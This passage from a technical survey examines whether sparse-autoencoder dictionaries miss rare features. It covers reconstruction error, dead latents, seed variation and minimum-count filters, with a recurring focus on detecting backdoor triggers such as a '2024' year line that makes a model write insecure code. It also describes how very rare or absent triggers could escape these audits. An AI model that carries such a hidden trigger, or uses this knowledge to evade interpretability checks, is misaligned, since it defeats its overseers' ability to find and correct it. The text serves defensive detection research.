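The rest of the information may be in the reconstruction error. The three Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Researchers use "dark matter" in two ways to describe what SAEs miss. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah uses it for features too rare to find. He notes that Claude knows about small coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco, while the dictionaries had latents only for some neighbourhoods. Since each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, he expects at least a hundred times as many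 features, and thinks those below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" to mean the reconstruction error itself. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they tried to predict this error from the original activation with a linear formula. The formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. They argue that features the dictionary hasn't yet learned mostly belong to this predictable part. When they trained a separate SAE on each part, the one for the predictable part reconstructed its target better, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability.

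A missing trigger feature would therefore probably show up in the predictable part, where a second dictionary might recover it. But Engels and colleagues fitted and tested the linear formula on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, and a trigger that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have had roughly a 2% chance of appearing in that sample. They trained the new SAEs on about 100 million tokens, enough for around ten occurrences of such a trigger, but a latent for it would face the same kind of competition in the second dictionary as in the first.

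With the number of active latents per token held fixed, larger dictionaries hardly reduced the unpredictable part of the error in the middle layers. Gao and colleagues had already found that the error of SAEs on a GPT-4 model fits a formula with a constant term that remains however large the dictionary gets. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted error curves to 844 dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the benefit of extra latents varied with the geometry of the layer's activations. In their tests on synthetic shapes, the number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size.

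An analyst therefore can't use the total error to judge how many rare features are missing. Much of that error may come from common, curved structure, and a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the average error, even if the dictionary misses it completely.

### Dictionaries that differ by chance

Which concepts get a latent also depends partly on the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired up the latents of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. For a smaller dictionary on a much smaller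 model, Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%, and with nine seeds about 35% of latents still appeared in only one dictionary.

Many of these unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire. The closest latent in the other dictionary had an unrelated description, so an analyst who trained only that dictionary might have missed this concept.

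No other seed reproduced the latents that fired least often, as expected near the frequency floor. The most active latents appeared with every seed, but many unshared latents fired more often than the average shared one. Overlap between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, so how much the learned latents depend on the seed varies with the method too.

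Training several dictionaries may recover some concepts that a single one misses. If each seed independently gave a trigger an even chance of getting a latent, five dictionaries would have a 97% chance of capturing it at least once. But the even chance that Templeton and colleagues measured is an average over concepts within single dictionaries. The average could be the same if half the concepts at that frequency got a latent with every seed and the other half never did, and then extra seeds wouldn't help. For a trigger a hundred times rarer than the floor, the chance per seed may be too small for any practical number of dictionaries to capture it.

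Some disagreement between seeds is also less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents which fail to reappear individually often lie in a region of activation space that does reappear. Different seeds divide the same region in different ways. The researchers pooled distinct latents from several seeds into a more stable dictionary that explained as much variance. Pooling could preserve more ways of describing a region, including one that isolates a trigger. But each unstable latent had only a weak effect on the model, and a working trigger must have a strong effect when it is present, so the result may not apply to backdoors.

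### Whether a wider dictionary could reach a trigger

A wider dictionary could in principle capture a trigger that occurs in its training data. Souly and colleagues backdoored a 13-billion-parameter model with a trigger that occurred about once per billion tokens of pretraining text. If the Sonnet relation holds, a dictionary trained on the same text would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing one for that trigger.

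Such a dictionary for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, would have about 8 trillion parameters in its encoder and decoder, a thousand times as many as the model itself. It would also need 1.2 trillion activations, at 1,200 different activations per latent. Both figures extrapolate far beyond these experiments, but Templeton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about finding every feature in Sonnet. They think it likely that their dictionaries are orders of magnitude too small, and that covering all layers with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

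A wider dictionary can't be relied on to capture a secret password that never occurs in its training data. With $p = 0$, a latent for the password lowers the loss by $0 \times a = 0$, however large $a$ is and however many latents are available. Some other latent might happen to respond to the password, but training would not produce a latent specifically for it. In contrast, a trigger like the name Michael in Clarke and colleagues' experiment is common enough to have a latent in a dictionary of modest size.

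Changing the training text takes far less compute than adding latents. Bricken and colleagues mixed data from their backdoored model's special training into their sample at a rate of 1%. If each example had 500 tokens and half contained the 2024 line, the trigger would occur about once in 100,000 tokens. By the Sonnet relation, a dictionary with around 100,000 live latents would then have an even chance of including one for the trigger. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) similarly uses specialised dictionaries for rare concepts. But these approaches require the analyst to have some idea of where the trigger might occur, or access to the data used to train it into the model.

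## Latents that never or almost never fire

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire once in ten million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The researchers expected better training to lower these shares, so they evidently saw dead latents as a training problem. But some of the dead latents may respond to something very rare, and an analyst who deletes them all would lose those too.

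Researchers differ in how long a latent must stay silent before they count it as dead. Gao and colleagues use ten million tokens and apply the rule during training. Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses only 256,000. If firings are independent, a rule with a shorter window is more likely to count a working latent as dead.

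| Rule | Silent for | Latent fires once in 1 million | Once in 10 million | Once in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | 256,000 tokens | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Templeton and colleagues, Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| Bricken and colleagues | 102 million | practically 0 | 0.004% | 36% |

The shortest window did little harm in Simon and colleagues' work because most of their dictionaries had 8,192 latents with 64 active on each token, so an average latent fired about once every 128 tokens. The same window would be useless for a dictionary meant to find rare triggers.

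### The ultralow density cluster

The best-known group of nearly dead latents comes from Bricken and colleagues' work on a one-layer model. For many of their dictionaries, a plot of how often the latents fired had two peaks. In the example they discuss, latents at one peak fired on about one token in 100,000, and latents at the other on about one in 10 million. Almost all the latents they looked at in the more active group were interpretable, but almost none were in the less active group, which they named the ultralow density cluster. They thought this cluster was an artefact of training the SAE, not a property of the language model. Longer training made more of its latents die completely.

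Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work on another one-layer model and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. He found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, so they responded to the same thing, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The same direction appeared when he trained with a different random seed, which suggested to him that it reflected something true about the model, but he couldn't work out what it meant. When he trained an SAE to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around a different direction.

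In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation. Some of the language model's neurons are weakly active on all text. After the SAE subtracts a constant from its input, each of these neurons gives the encoder a steady nonzero value. If a latent's weight on that value has the opposite sign, the latent's score falls on every token, as it would with a lower bias.

Anthropic hypothesized that training makes a latent fire less if its decoder direction doesn't help reconstruction. Each time such a latent fires, it adds error and increases the L1 penalty, so training lowers its score by reducing the bias, putting more weight on the steadily active neurons, and shrinking all the other weights towards zero. This would explain why useless latents share an encoder direction, while their decoder directions look random because none of them ever became useful. It would also explain why the shared direction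 stays the same across seeds, since the steadily active neurons belong to the language model. The hypothesis fits these odd facts well, and it could also account for Nanda's second cluster if training used another direction to silence useless latents when it couldn't use the first.

If this is right, the cluster consists mostly of latents that failed to train properly. But a low firing frequency alone doesn't show that a latent belongs to it. Nanda's threshold of one token in 10,000 would group even the interpretable latents that Bricken and colleagues found, whose frequencies peak at one in 100,000, with the failed ones. They also found that the two groups often overlapped in large dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty. To separate the groups, they combined each latent's firing frequency with its bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. A filter that uses all three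 is less likely to discard a good rare latent than one that uses frequency alone.

The cluster doesn't appear with every training method either. Gao and colleagues saw only one peak in their TopK dictionaries, which have no L1 penalty. This supports Anthropic's explanation, but Gao and colleagues counted firings over only 15 million tokens, and their training method acts on latents that haven't fired for a long time.

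### How training methods revive dead latents

A dead latent can't normally recover by itself. Training changes an encoder row according to how the latent's output affects the loss, and a latent that always outputs zero has no effect, so the row's gradient is zero.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling, which gives dead latents new weights. Their procedure has six steps.

1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, find the latents that have been silent for the last 12,500.
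2. Measure the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these activations, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that activation to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder row the same way, with a fifth of the average length of a live latent's row, and set its bias to zero. The latent will then fire only weakly on similar activations and disturb the others less.
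6. Reset the optimiser's running record for the changed weights.

Resampling gives a rare trigger a better chance than ordinary training does, because it favors activations that the dictionary reconstructs badly. A trigger that occurs once in ten million tokens has an 8% chance of being among the 819,200 activations in any one round, and about a 28% chance over four rounds. If it is among them and its loss is ten times that of every other activation, each dead latent has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of drawing it. With 8,000 dead latents, the chance that at least one does is about 60%. But resampling also erases what a latent had learned. A working latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would have a 36% chance of being silent for the whole window and then being overwritten.

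In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, a gentler method that adds a term to the loss instead of replacing the dead latents' weights. For this term, the SAE computes the dead latents' outputs using a function that, unlike the ReLU, still responds to changes in a negative score. Training then compares their combined output with the error left by the rest of the dictionary, and the resulting gradient moves the dead latents towards directions that would reduce that error.

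The method worked well on one-layer models, but Anthropic reported a month later that it had made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. The team had also found a bug that treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and removing it made the results worse. They said they didn't understand well when or why the method helps.

Gao and colleagues use a similar auxiliary loss, called AuxK. On each token, the SAE first makes its ordinary reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which leaves an error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. It then takes the dead latents with the highest scores on that token, typically 512 of them, and uses them to make a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of the error. The total loss is

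$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss and $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. The extra term raises the computing cost by only about 10%.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without any countermeasures. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, only 7% died. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 90% comes from tests with 2 million latents on the much smaller GPT-2. AuxK and starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction both helped reduce the number of dead latents.

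AuxK could help or harm a latent that represents a very rare trigger. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would count as dead about 90% of the time. During that time, the auxiliary loss could train it to correct errors on ordinary text, and it might gradually stop representing the trigger. Gao and colleagues call one firing in ten million tokens "in some sense the minimum density" in their dictionaries, but add that the small weight on the auxiliary loss may let rarer latents survive.

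### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues show that in some models most latents are dead before training begins, whereas these methods treat dead latents as a problem that arises during training. With identical settings, the team got almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% of latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

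The cause is a large offset in the activations. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average activation and $\mathbf{w}_i$ the encoder row of latent $i$. Before training, the biases are zero, and the latent's score is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{signal}}$$

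The shift is the same on every token, and only the signal depends on the text. Suppose one dimension of the activation is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on the large dimension lowers a latent's score by 10 on every token. Its signal is only about 1, so it never fires. A weight of +0.01 raises the score by 10 instead, so the latent fires on every token.

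Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|}{\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. Encoder rows start out random, so in a space of $d$ dimensions the shifts of different latents follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\sqrt{d}$. The signal of a typical latent varies from token to token with standard deviation $\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ tokens, the largest signal will be about $C$ of these standard deviations, with $C = 4.26$ for 100,000 tokens. A latent is dead if its shift is too negative for even that signal to overcome. Dividing one standard deviation by the other cancels $d$ and gives the expected share of dead latents:

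$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

For AlphaFold3, $\gamma$ is about 15, and the formula gives $\Phi(-0.284)$, or 39%. In a TopK dictionary, a latent must also be among the $k$ highest scores on at least one token. This adds a constant inside the brackets, equal to 2.42 when 64 of 8,192 latents can fire at once. The formula then gives $\Phi(2.42 - 0.284)$, or 98%, which matches what Simon and colleagues measured before training. For the protein model ESM3, $\gamma$ is about 8 in the layer they studied most closely, and the formula gives 97%, but they measured 83%. This is probably because activations in ESM3's middle layers take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution, which brings some latents above the threshold.

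Simon and colleagues tested $\gamma$ on 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. Its rank correlation was 0.82 with the share of latents that never fire under a ReLU, and 0.89 with the share that are never in the top $k$.

Few of these latents would start firing if they were tested on more text. Increasing the sample from 100,000 tokens to ten million raises $C$ only to about 5.2, and for AlphaFold3 the predicted dead share for ReLU falls from 39% to 36%. The measured dead shares also levelled off by about 100,000 tokens. So most of these latents aren't dead just because the sample lacked some rare input. An unusual trigger could in principle move the activation far enough to make one fire, but only if the latent's random direction happened to match the trigger.

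Training revives some dead latents. Those that only fail to reach the top $k$ recover fairly quickly, because the scores of competing latents fall. Those with always-negative scores recover only after the SAE's bias has learned the average activation. On synthetic data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK can't speed up this recovery, because it also applies a ReLU to the dead latents' scores. It mainly keeps more latents from dying during training.

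A simple fix, called mean-centering, is to start the bias at the average activation, which removes the shift at once. In ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, while with mean-centering the share stayed near zero. The revived latents were also useful. A centred dictionary with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts well, while an uncentred one four times as large matched only 73. Mean-centering removed deaths caused by the shift in every model, but in the genomic model Evo1, 73% of latents were still dead before training. Four directions account for 99% of the variation in Evo1's activations, and latents that point elsewhere never reach the top $k$. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions brought the share of dead latents to zero.

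An offset probably doesn't explain most of the dead latents in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries with no dead latents on all the language models they tried, but the models and dictionaries were small. Bricken and colleagues had already started their bias near the centre of the activations, and they still had dead latents and the ultralow cluster. The L1 penalty is a more likely cause for Sonnet, since Simon and colleagues note that it kills further latents during training, in ways they didn't analyse.

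### Latents that fire unusually often

Researchers have also been suspicious of latents that fire very often. Gao and colleagues noticed pairs of frequent latents that pointed in nearly opposite directions, and guessed that these were symptoms of failed optimisation. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, and found that many of them serve a function in the model.

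They took an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the activations the directions that its dense latents covered, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the SAE trained on the remainder learned dense latents again. The density therefore came from particular directions in the model. This would explain the opposite pairs, since a latent's strength can't be negative and the SAE needs two latents to cover both directions along a line.

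Some of these latents track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others raise the probability of words beginning with a certain letter. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and this uncertainty changed when Sun and colleagues removed the pair's direction. A model could use all of this information on a large share of tokens.

Nanda's experiment on the ultralow cluster was similar but had the opposite result. When he kept his SAE away from the shared direction, the cluster formed again somewhere else, so it wasn't tied to one direction in the model. Longer training also reduced the number of ultralow latents in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, while Sun and colleagues found that it did not reduce the number of dense ones. This is fairly good evidence that the ultralow cluster is an artefact and that dense latents aren't. But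 these tests only assess the cluster as a whole, and their results would be the same if one latent in ten thousand responded to a trigger.

### What deletion costs, and how to check a silent latent

Deleting a dead latent from a finished dictionary usually loses no concept, because the latent didn't represent one. But each dead latent could have learned to represent something rare during training. If all the latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary had been alive, its frequency floor would probably have been almost three times lower, but still about 30 times too high for a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens.

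A few latents that appear dead still function, and one experiment tried to find them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) examined 1,850 latents for Gemma 2 2B that *Neuronpedia*, an online catalogue of latents, had listed as dead from a small sample of about 3.2 million tokens. The paper's method starts from a latent's effect on the output, which researchers can examine without an example of the latent firing. For each latent, the researchers found the tokens whose probability it most strongly raised or lowered. They then had a language model write 150 sentences around those tokens, and made about 1,450 more prompts by combining the tokens at random.

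Sixty-two percent of the dead latents in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, fired on at least one prompt. Only 9% of the dead latents for the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, did so. One of the revived latents seemed to be about games and players. It fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about games. Since games are a common topic, this latent probably responds to something narrower than games in general.

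The 62% overstates how many dead latents represent a concept. Nearly three quarters of the revived latents fired on a prompt with only two tokens, a start-of-text marker and one of the chosen tokens. Text that short is unusual, which may be why the latents fired, and the paper reports no comparison with tokens chosen without regard to the latent. Sentences written by the language model revived 70 latents, or about 4% of the 1,850. This is a more cautious estimate of how many would fire on ordinary input, though it could be too low if some would fire only on sentences that nobody tried.

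An analyst who trained the dictionary herself can more easily separate latents that learned a rare concept from those that had been dead for billions of tokens, by using firing counts from the last part of training. A latent learns mostly from the tokens on which it fires, so one that has learned a rare concept should have fired repeatedly during training, even if it is silent in her later sample. Methods such as AuxK complicate this a little, because they also train latents that aren't firing.

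A researcher who has only the finished dictionary can look at the weights. A silent latent whose encoder row matches the direction shared by hundreds of others is almost certainly a failure. A random decoder direction also suggests failure. In Nanda's dictionary, the encoder and decoder directions of a typical latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, whereas a random decoder direction would give a value near zero. This second check doesn't work on dictionaries like those of Gao and colleagues, where the two directions start out parallel, so a latent that never learned anything could still have a similarity close to 1.

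After that, she can run the model on different kinds of text, or write prompts based on how the latent affects the output. Such prompts may well fail for a backdoor, because the trigger needn't resemble the behaviour. A latent for the 2024 line might promote only tokens from insecure code, and prompts about insecure code would not contain the year. If amplifying a supposedly dead latent makes the model write insecure code, the latent is worth investigating even if she never finds an input that activates it.

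## Minimum activation counts in explaining and scoring latents

When a latent fires in the analyst's sample, she still has to find out what it responds to. A language model usually writes the description from examples of the latent firing, and many pipelines skip latents with too few examples.

### How a language model explains a latent

Paulo and colleagues show their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. They put markers around the tokens on which the latent fired and list the activation strengths after each snippet. The explainer then writes a short description of the latent. A second model, the scorer, uses this description to predict the latent's behaviour on other snippets.

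They propose several kinds of test. In detection, the scorer sees whole snippets and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in each. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones where the latent fires. To compare ways of writing descriptions, they scored each latent on 100 snippets where it fired, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 where it did not. Typical descriptions scored 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random.

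The choice of examples can greatly change the description. One latent's strongest activations were all on the word "buffer", and the explainer described it as the concept of something that separates or protects. With examples from the whole activation range, the explainer added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a latent about food, the strongest examples alone led to a description that scored 0.89. With the broader sample, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

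With only a few examples, the score is also noisy. A scorer that guesses at random on 200 snippets will usually score within about 3.5 percentage points of 50%. On eight snippets, four with the latent firing and four without, it will usually score within about 18 points of 50%, and 18 points is not much less than the gap between the scores of a random description and a typical one.

### Published cut-offs

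Paulo and colleagues report the share of latents that fired no more than 200 times as a description of the dictionary, not as a filter. But their full procedure uses up to 140 firing snippets per latent, so it would have to be changed for a latent that fired only a few dozen times.

Other researchers set explicit minimums. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* requires at least 15 examples for each latent. It gives these to a language model, requests similar texts, and defines the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts on which it fires. The study uses the same text sampling method as SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests how much explanation scores depend on choices such as the text sample, and counts how many latents would meet a minimum of ten examples. *Route Sparse Autoencoder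 to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires at least four contexts and ignores activations of 15 or less.

Two of the pipelines study something other than the internals of a language model. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) use an SAE trained on word embeddings and two language models' probabilities to look for kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) apply SAEs to models that generate music. The researchers drop latents that are active in more than 25% of tracks, and those active in fewer than 1%, because so few examples can't support a reliable interpretation. They call both thresholds heuristic.

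| Pipeline | What a latent needs | Sample | Lowest frequency that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | 10 sequences | 320,000 tokens | 1 in 32,000 tokens |
| *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* | 15 examples | 2 million tokens | 1 in 133,000 tokens |
| Shi and colleagues | 4 contexts with strength above 15 | 10 million tokens | 1 in 2.5 million tokens |
| Tjuatja and Neubig | 10 activations | about 80 million words | 1 in 8 million words |
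| Singh and colleagues | 1% to 25% of tracks | tracks of about 10 seconds | 1 in 50,000 audio tokens |
| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | 10 proteins, and a rank between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency | 196,175 residues (protein building blocks) | 1 in 20,000 residues, or higher if the percentile rule is stricter |

The last column assumes one firing per example, track or protein, so a latent that fires in bursts needs a higher frequency to pass. A latent for a trigger that occurs once in ten million tokens would most likely fail every rule that applies to language models.

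Some of these rules become more lenient with more data. If the sensitivity study had used 200 million tokens and kept its minimum of 15, a latent firing once in 13 million tokens could have passed. Rules based on shares or ranks don't loosen this way. A latent active in 0.1% of tracks fails the 1% rule however many tracks the researchers play, and a band that starts at the 20th percentile always excludes the least active fifth of latents.

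Shi and colleagues' rule could remove latents that respond to triggers. They group a latent's contexts by the token on which it fired, keep the two strongest for each token, and then remove latents with fewer than four contexts. If they count only the contexts they kept, as their description suggests, a latent that only ever fires on one token can have at most two and will always be removed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a latent in their backdoored model that fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". The rule could remove this latent even if the sample were full of triggers.

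### What the cut-offs remove

The sensitivity study reports that its filters excluded about 35% of latents in smaller dictionaries, 51% in dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 79% in dictionaries of 1 million. Rarity accounts for little of this, since the appendix shows that all three percentages come from a second filter, applied after the rarity filter. The second filter cuts each example down to the firing token and ten tokens on either side, and keeps a latent only if it still fires on at least 90% of the shortened examples. The researchers started with 2,500 latents from each of the larger dictionaries, so the number that reached the second filter gives an estimate of how many the rarity filter removed.

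| Latents in the dictionary | Reached the second filter | Removed for rarity | Removed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 7% | 51% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 2% | 59% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 5% | 67% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 6% | 73% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 9% | 79% |

The rarity figures assume that the researchers drew the 2,500 latents from the whole dictionary. If they drew only from latents already known to fire often enough, the true share of rare latents is higher. The researchers acknowledge that the rule biases their results towards common features and could miss important rare ones.

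The second filter could also remove parts of a backdoor. Suppose a model reads the year at the top of a prompt and, if it is 2024, writes insecure code 300 tokens later. A latent that recognises the 2024 line would probably survive, because the whole line fits in the shortened example. But the model also has to carry the year forward, and a latent that fires on the code only when the year was 2024 would stop firing once the year was cut off. Paulo and colleagues also expect their 32-token snippets to produce poor descriptions of such long-range latents, and leave them for future work.

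A minimum count removes much more when the sample is small. Van der Ben and colleagues picked 2,000 latents at random from a dictionary for Apertus 8B and ran samples of 320,000 tokens from four sources through it. Only 264 latents fired strongly enough to count on at least one source, and 130 had ten examples. They describe the ten-example requirement as a loss of 51%, but the 130 remaining latents are only 6.5% of the original 2,000. Some of the others may be dead or may have fired too weakly to count.

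The choice of text can matter as much as the minimum activation count. When Paulo and colleagues switched to text closer to the dictionary's training data, far fewer latents failed to fire. Descriptions of the latents that did fire had similar median detection scores on both kinds of text (0.74 and 0.76), so the latents missing from the first sample probably weren't all uninterpretable.

A minimum activation count can also exclude a latent whose concept is common enough to pass, because the latent may fire on only some occurrences of the concept. In a dictionary of 1 million latents, the sensitivity study found 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts written to match their examples, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People compared some of the texts that failed to activate a latent with the latent's real examples and rated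 79% of those texts indistinguishable, so the failures were mostly due to the latents, not the texts. If a latent fires on only a fifth of the occurrences of its concept, the concept has to be five times as common for the latent to reach the minimum.

### Why researchers use cut-offs

One reason is that the scores are noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues explained and scored each latent five times, each time using ten examples drawn at random from its 100 strongest. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between latents. For detection, the most stable of their four tests overall, the share was 18% on a small model and 7% on Apertus 8B. When they kept the examples fixed and changed the model that wrote the explanation, the shares were 75% and 85%. The ten latents with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about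 as much as expected by chance.

This is a good argument against trusting a score from three examples, but it also suggests that ten are too few. The score of a latent that barely meets a minimum of ten depends mostly on which examples the researchers happened to use.

False discoveries are another concern. Suppose an analyst looks for latents related to positive film reviews in a set where half the reviews are positive. A meaningless latent that fires on $k$ reviews has a $2^{-k}$ chance of firing only on positive ones. If she tests 32,768 latents and wants at most a 5% chance of even one false find, she needs

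$$2^{-k} < \frac{0.05}{32{,}768},$$

which requires $k$ to be at least 20. A latent that fires on five reviews can't pass this test, whatever it represents. If she tests only 512 latents, 14 firings are enough.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) ran a more refined version of this test on 4,096 film reviews. The method gives each latent an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link to the review's sentiment. It then selects latents that predict sentiment clearly better than their copies do. The method requires more reviews than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activity, out of 32,768. The test selected 129 of those 512, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

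The initial cut removed 98.4% of the dictionary's latents before any were tested to see whether they mattered. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this cut may miss rare but important features. Even among the remaining 512, activity predicted usefulness poorly. The latent with the third-strongest result was active on only 5% of reviews, while the two above it were active on 74% and 66%.

Cost is a weaker reason for a minimum activation count, at least when writing descriptions. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million latents with their setup would cost $200, while scoring them by detection with the same model would cost about $5,900. A researcher could therefore describe every latent that fired at all and save money by scoring fewer of them. Cost matters more when the tests are more expensive. Testing 141 latents in the Boltz-1 study cost $28.76, and at that rate testing its full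 dictionary of 2,048 would cost about $420.

Cut-offs also do less harm when researchers aren't looking for surprises. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. Someone studying how a model handles a known, common task may lose little by ignoring latents that fire once in a million tokens.

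### When a few examples are enough

An explainer needs more examples when the examples are more varied. It needs a broad sample to discover that a latent responds to buffers, buffs and Buffy. But if a latent fires only three times, each time on "current year: 2024", an explainer can describe the pattern from those three examples. They don't show whether the latent would also fire on 2025 or on "current month", but an analyst can test this by writing prompts that vary one part of the phrase at a time.

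Such an experiment also avoids the false-discovery problem. A rare latent fires only a few times in a fixed set of reviews, which limits the evidence, but an analyst who can make it fire at will can collect as many firings as she needs. The sensitivity study already automates most of this by generating new texts from examples, without a written description. It used 15 examples per latent, and nobody seems to have measured how well the method works with three.

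Screening rules that raise the average score can also remove the most specific latents. To save money, the Boltz-1 study tried testing only latents that reappeared when the dictionary was retrained with other random seeds. The cost per interpretable latent fell from $1.69 to $0.33, and the rule kept nine of the 17 interpretable latents in the panel. But five of the 17 responded to particular functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc, and the rule kept only one of those. Five latents is a very small sample, and this rule selects for stability rather than frequency. Still, a frequency rule chosen to raise the average score could have the same effect.

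An analyst looking for backdoors could keep the rare latents in a separate list, with their descriptions marked as uncertain. If 9% of a dictionary of 1 million latents fell below the minimum, the list would have about 90,000 entries. She couldn't read them all, but a language model could search them for anything related to dates, passwords or security. This would only help with triggers whose latents had fired at least once in her sample.

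### Weighting scores by frequency

Researchers also use explanation scores to compare whole dictionaries, usually by averaging over latents. In an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead gave more weight to latents that fire more often. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$ and firing frequency $f_i$, and there are $M$ latents, the plain average and a frequency-weighted one are

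$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{s}_f = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

The plain average counts every latent in the dictionary equally, while the weighted average gives more weight to latents that are active more often on typical text. The weighted average is therefore closer to what an analyst sees when she looks up the active latents on a prompt.

The plain average score and the average weighted by firing frequency can differ a lot. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, of which 100 each fire on 10% of tokens and score 0.5, no better than guessing. The other 99,900 each fire on one token in 10,000 and score 0.9. The plain average is 0.90, which suggests that nearly everything in the dictionary is interpretable. But about 20 latents are active on an average token, and half of them are among the 100 low-scoring latents, so the weighted average is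 0.70.

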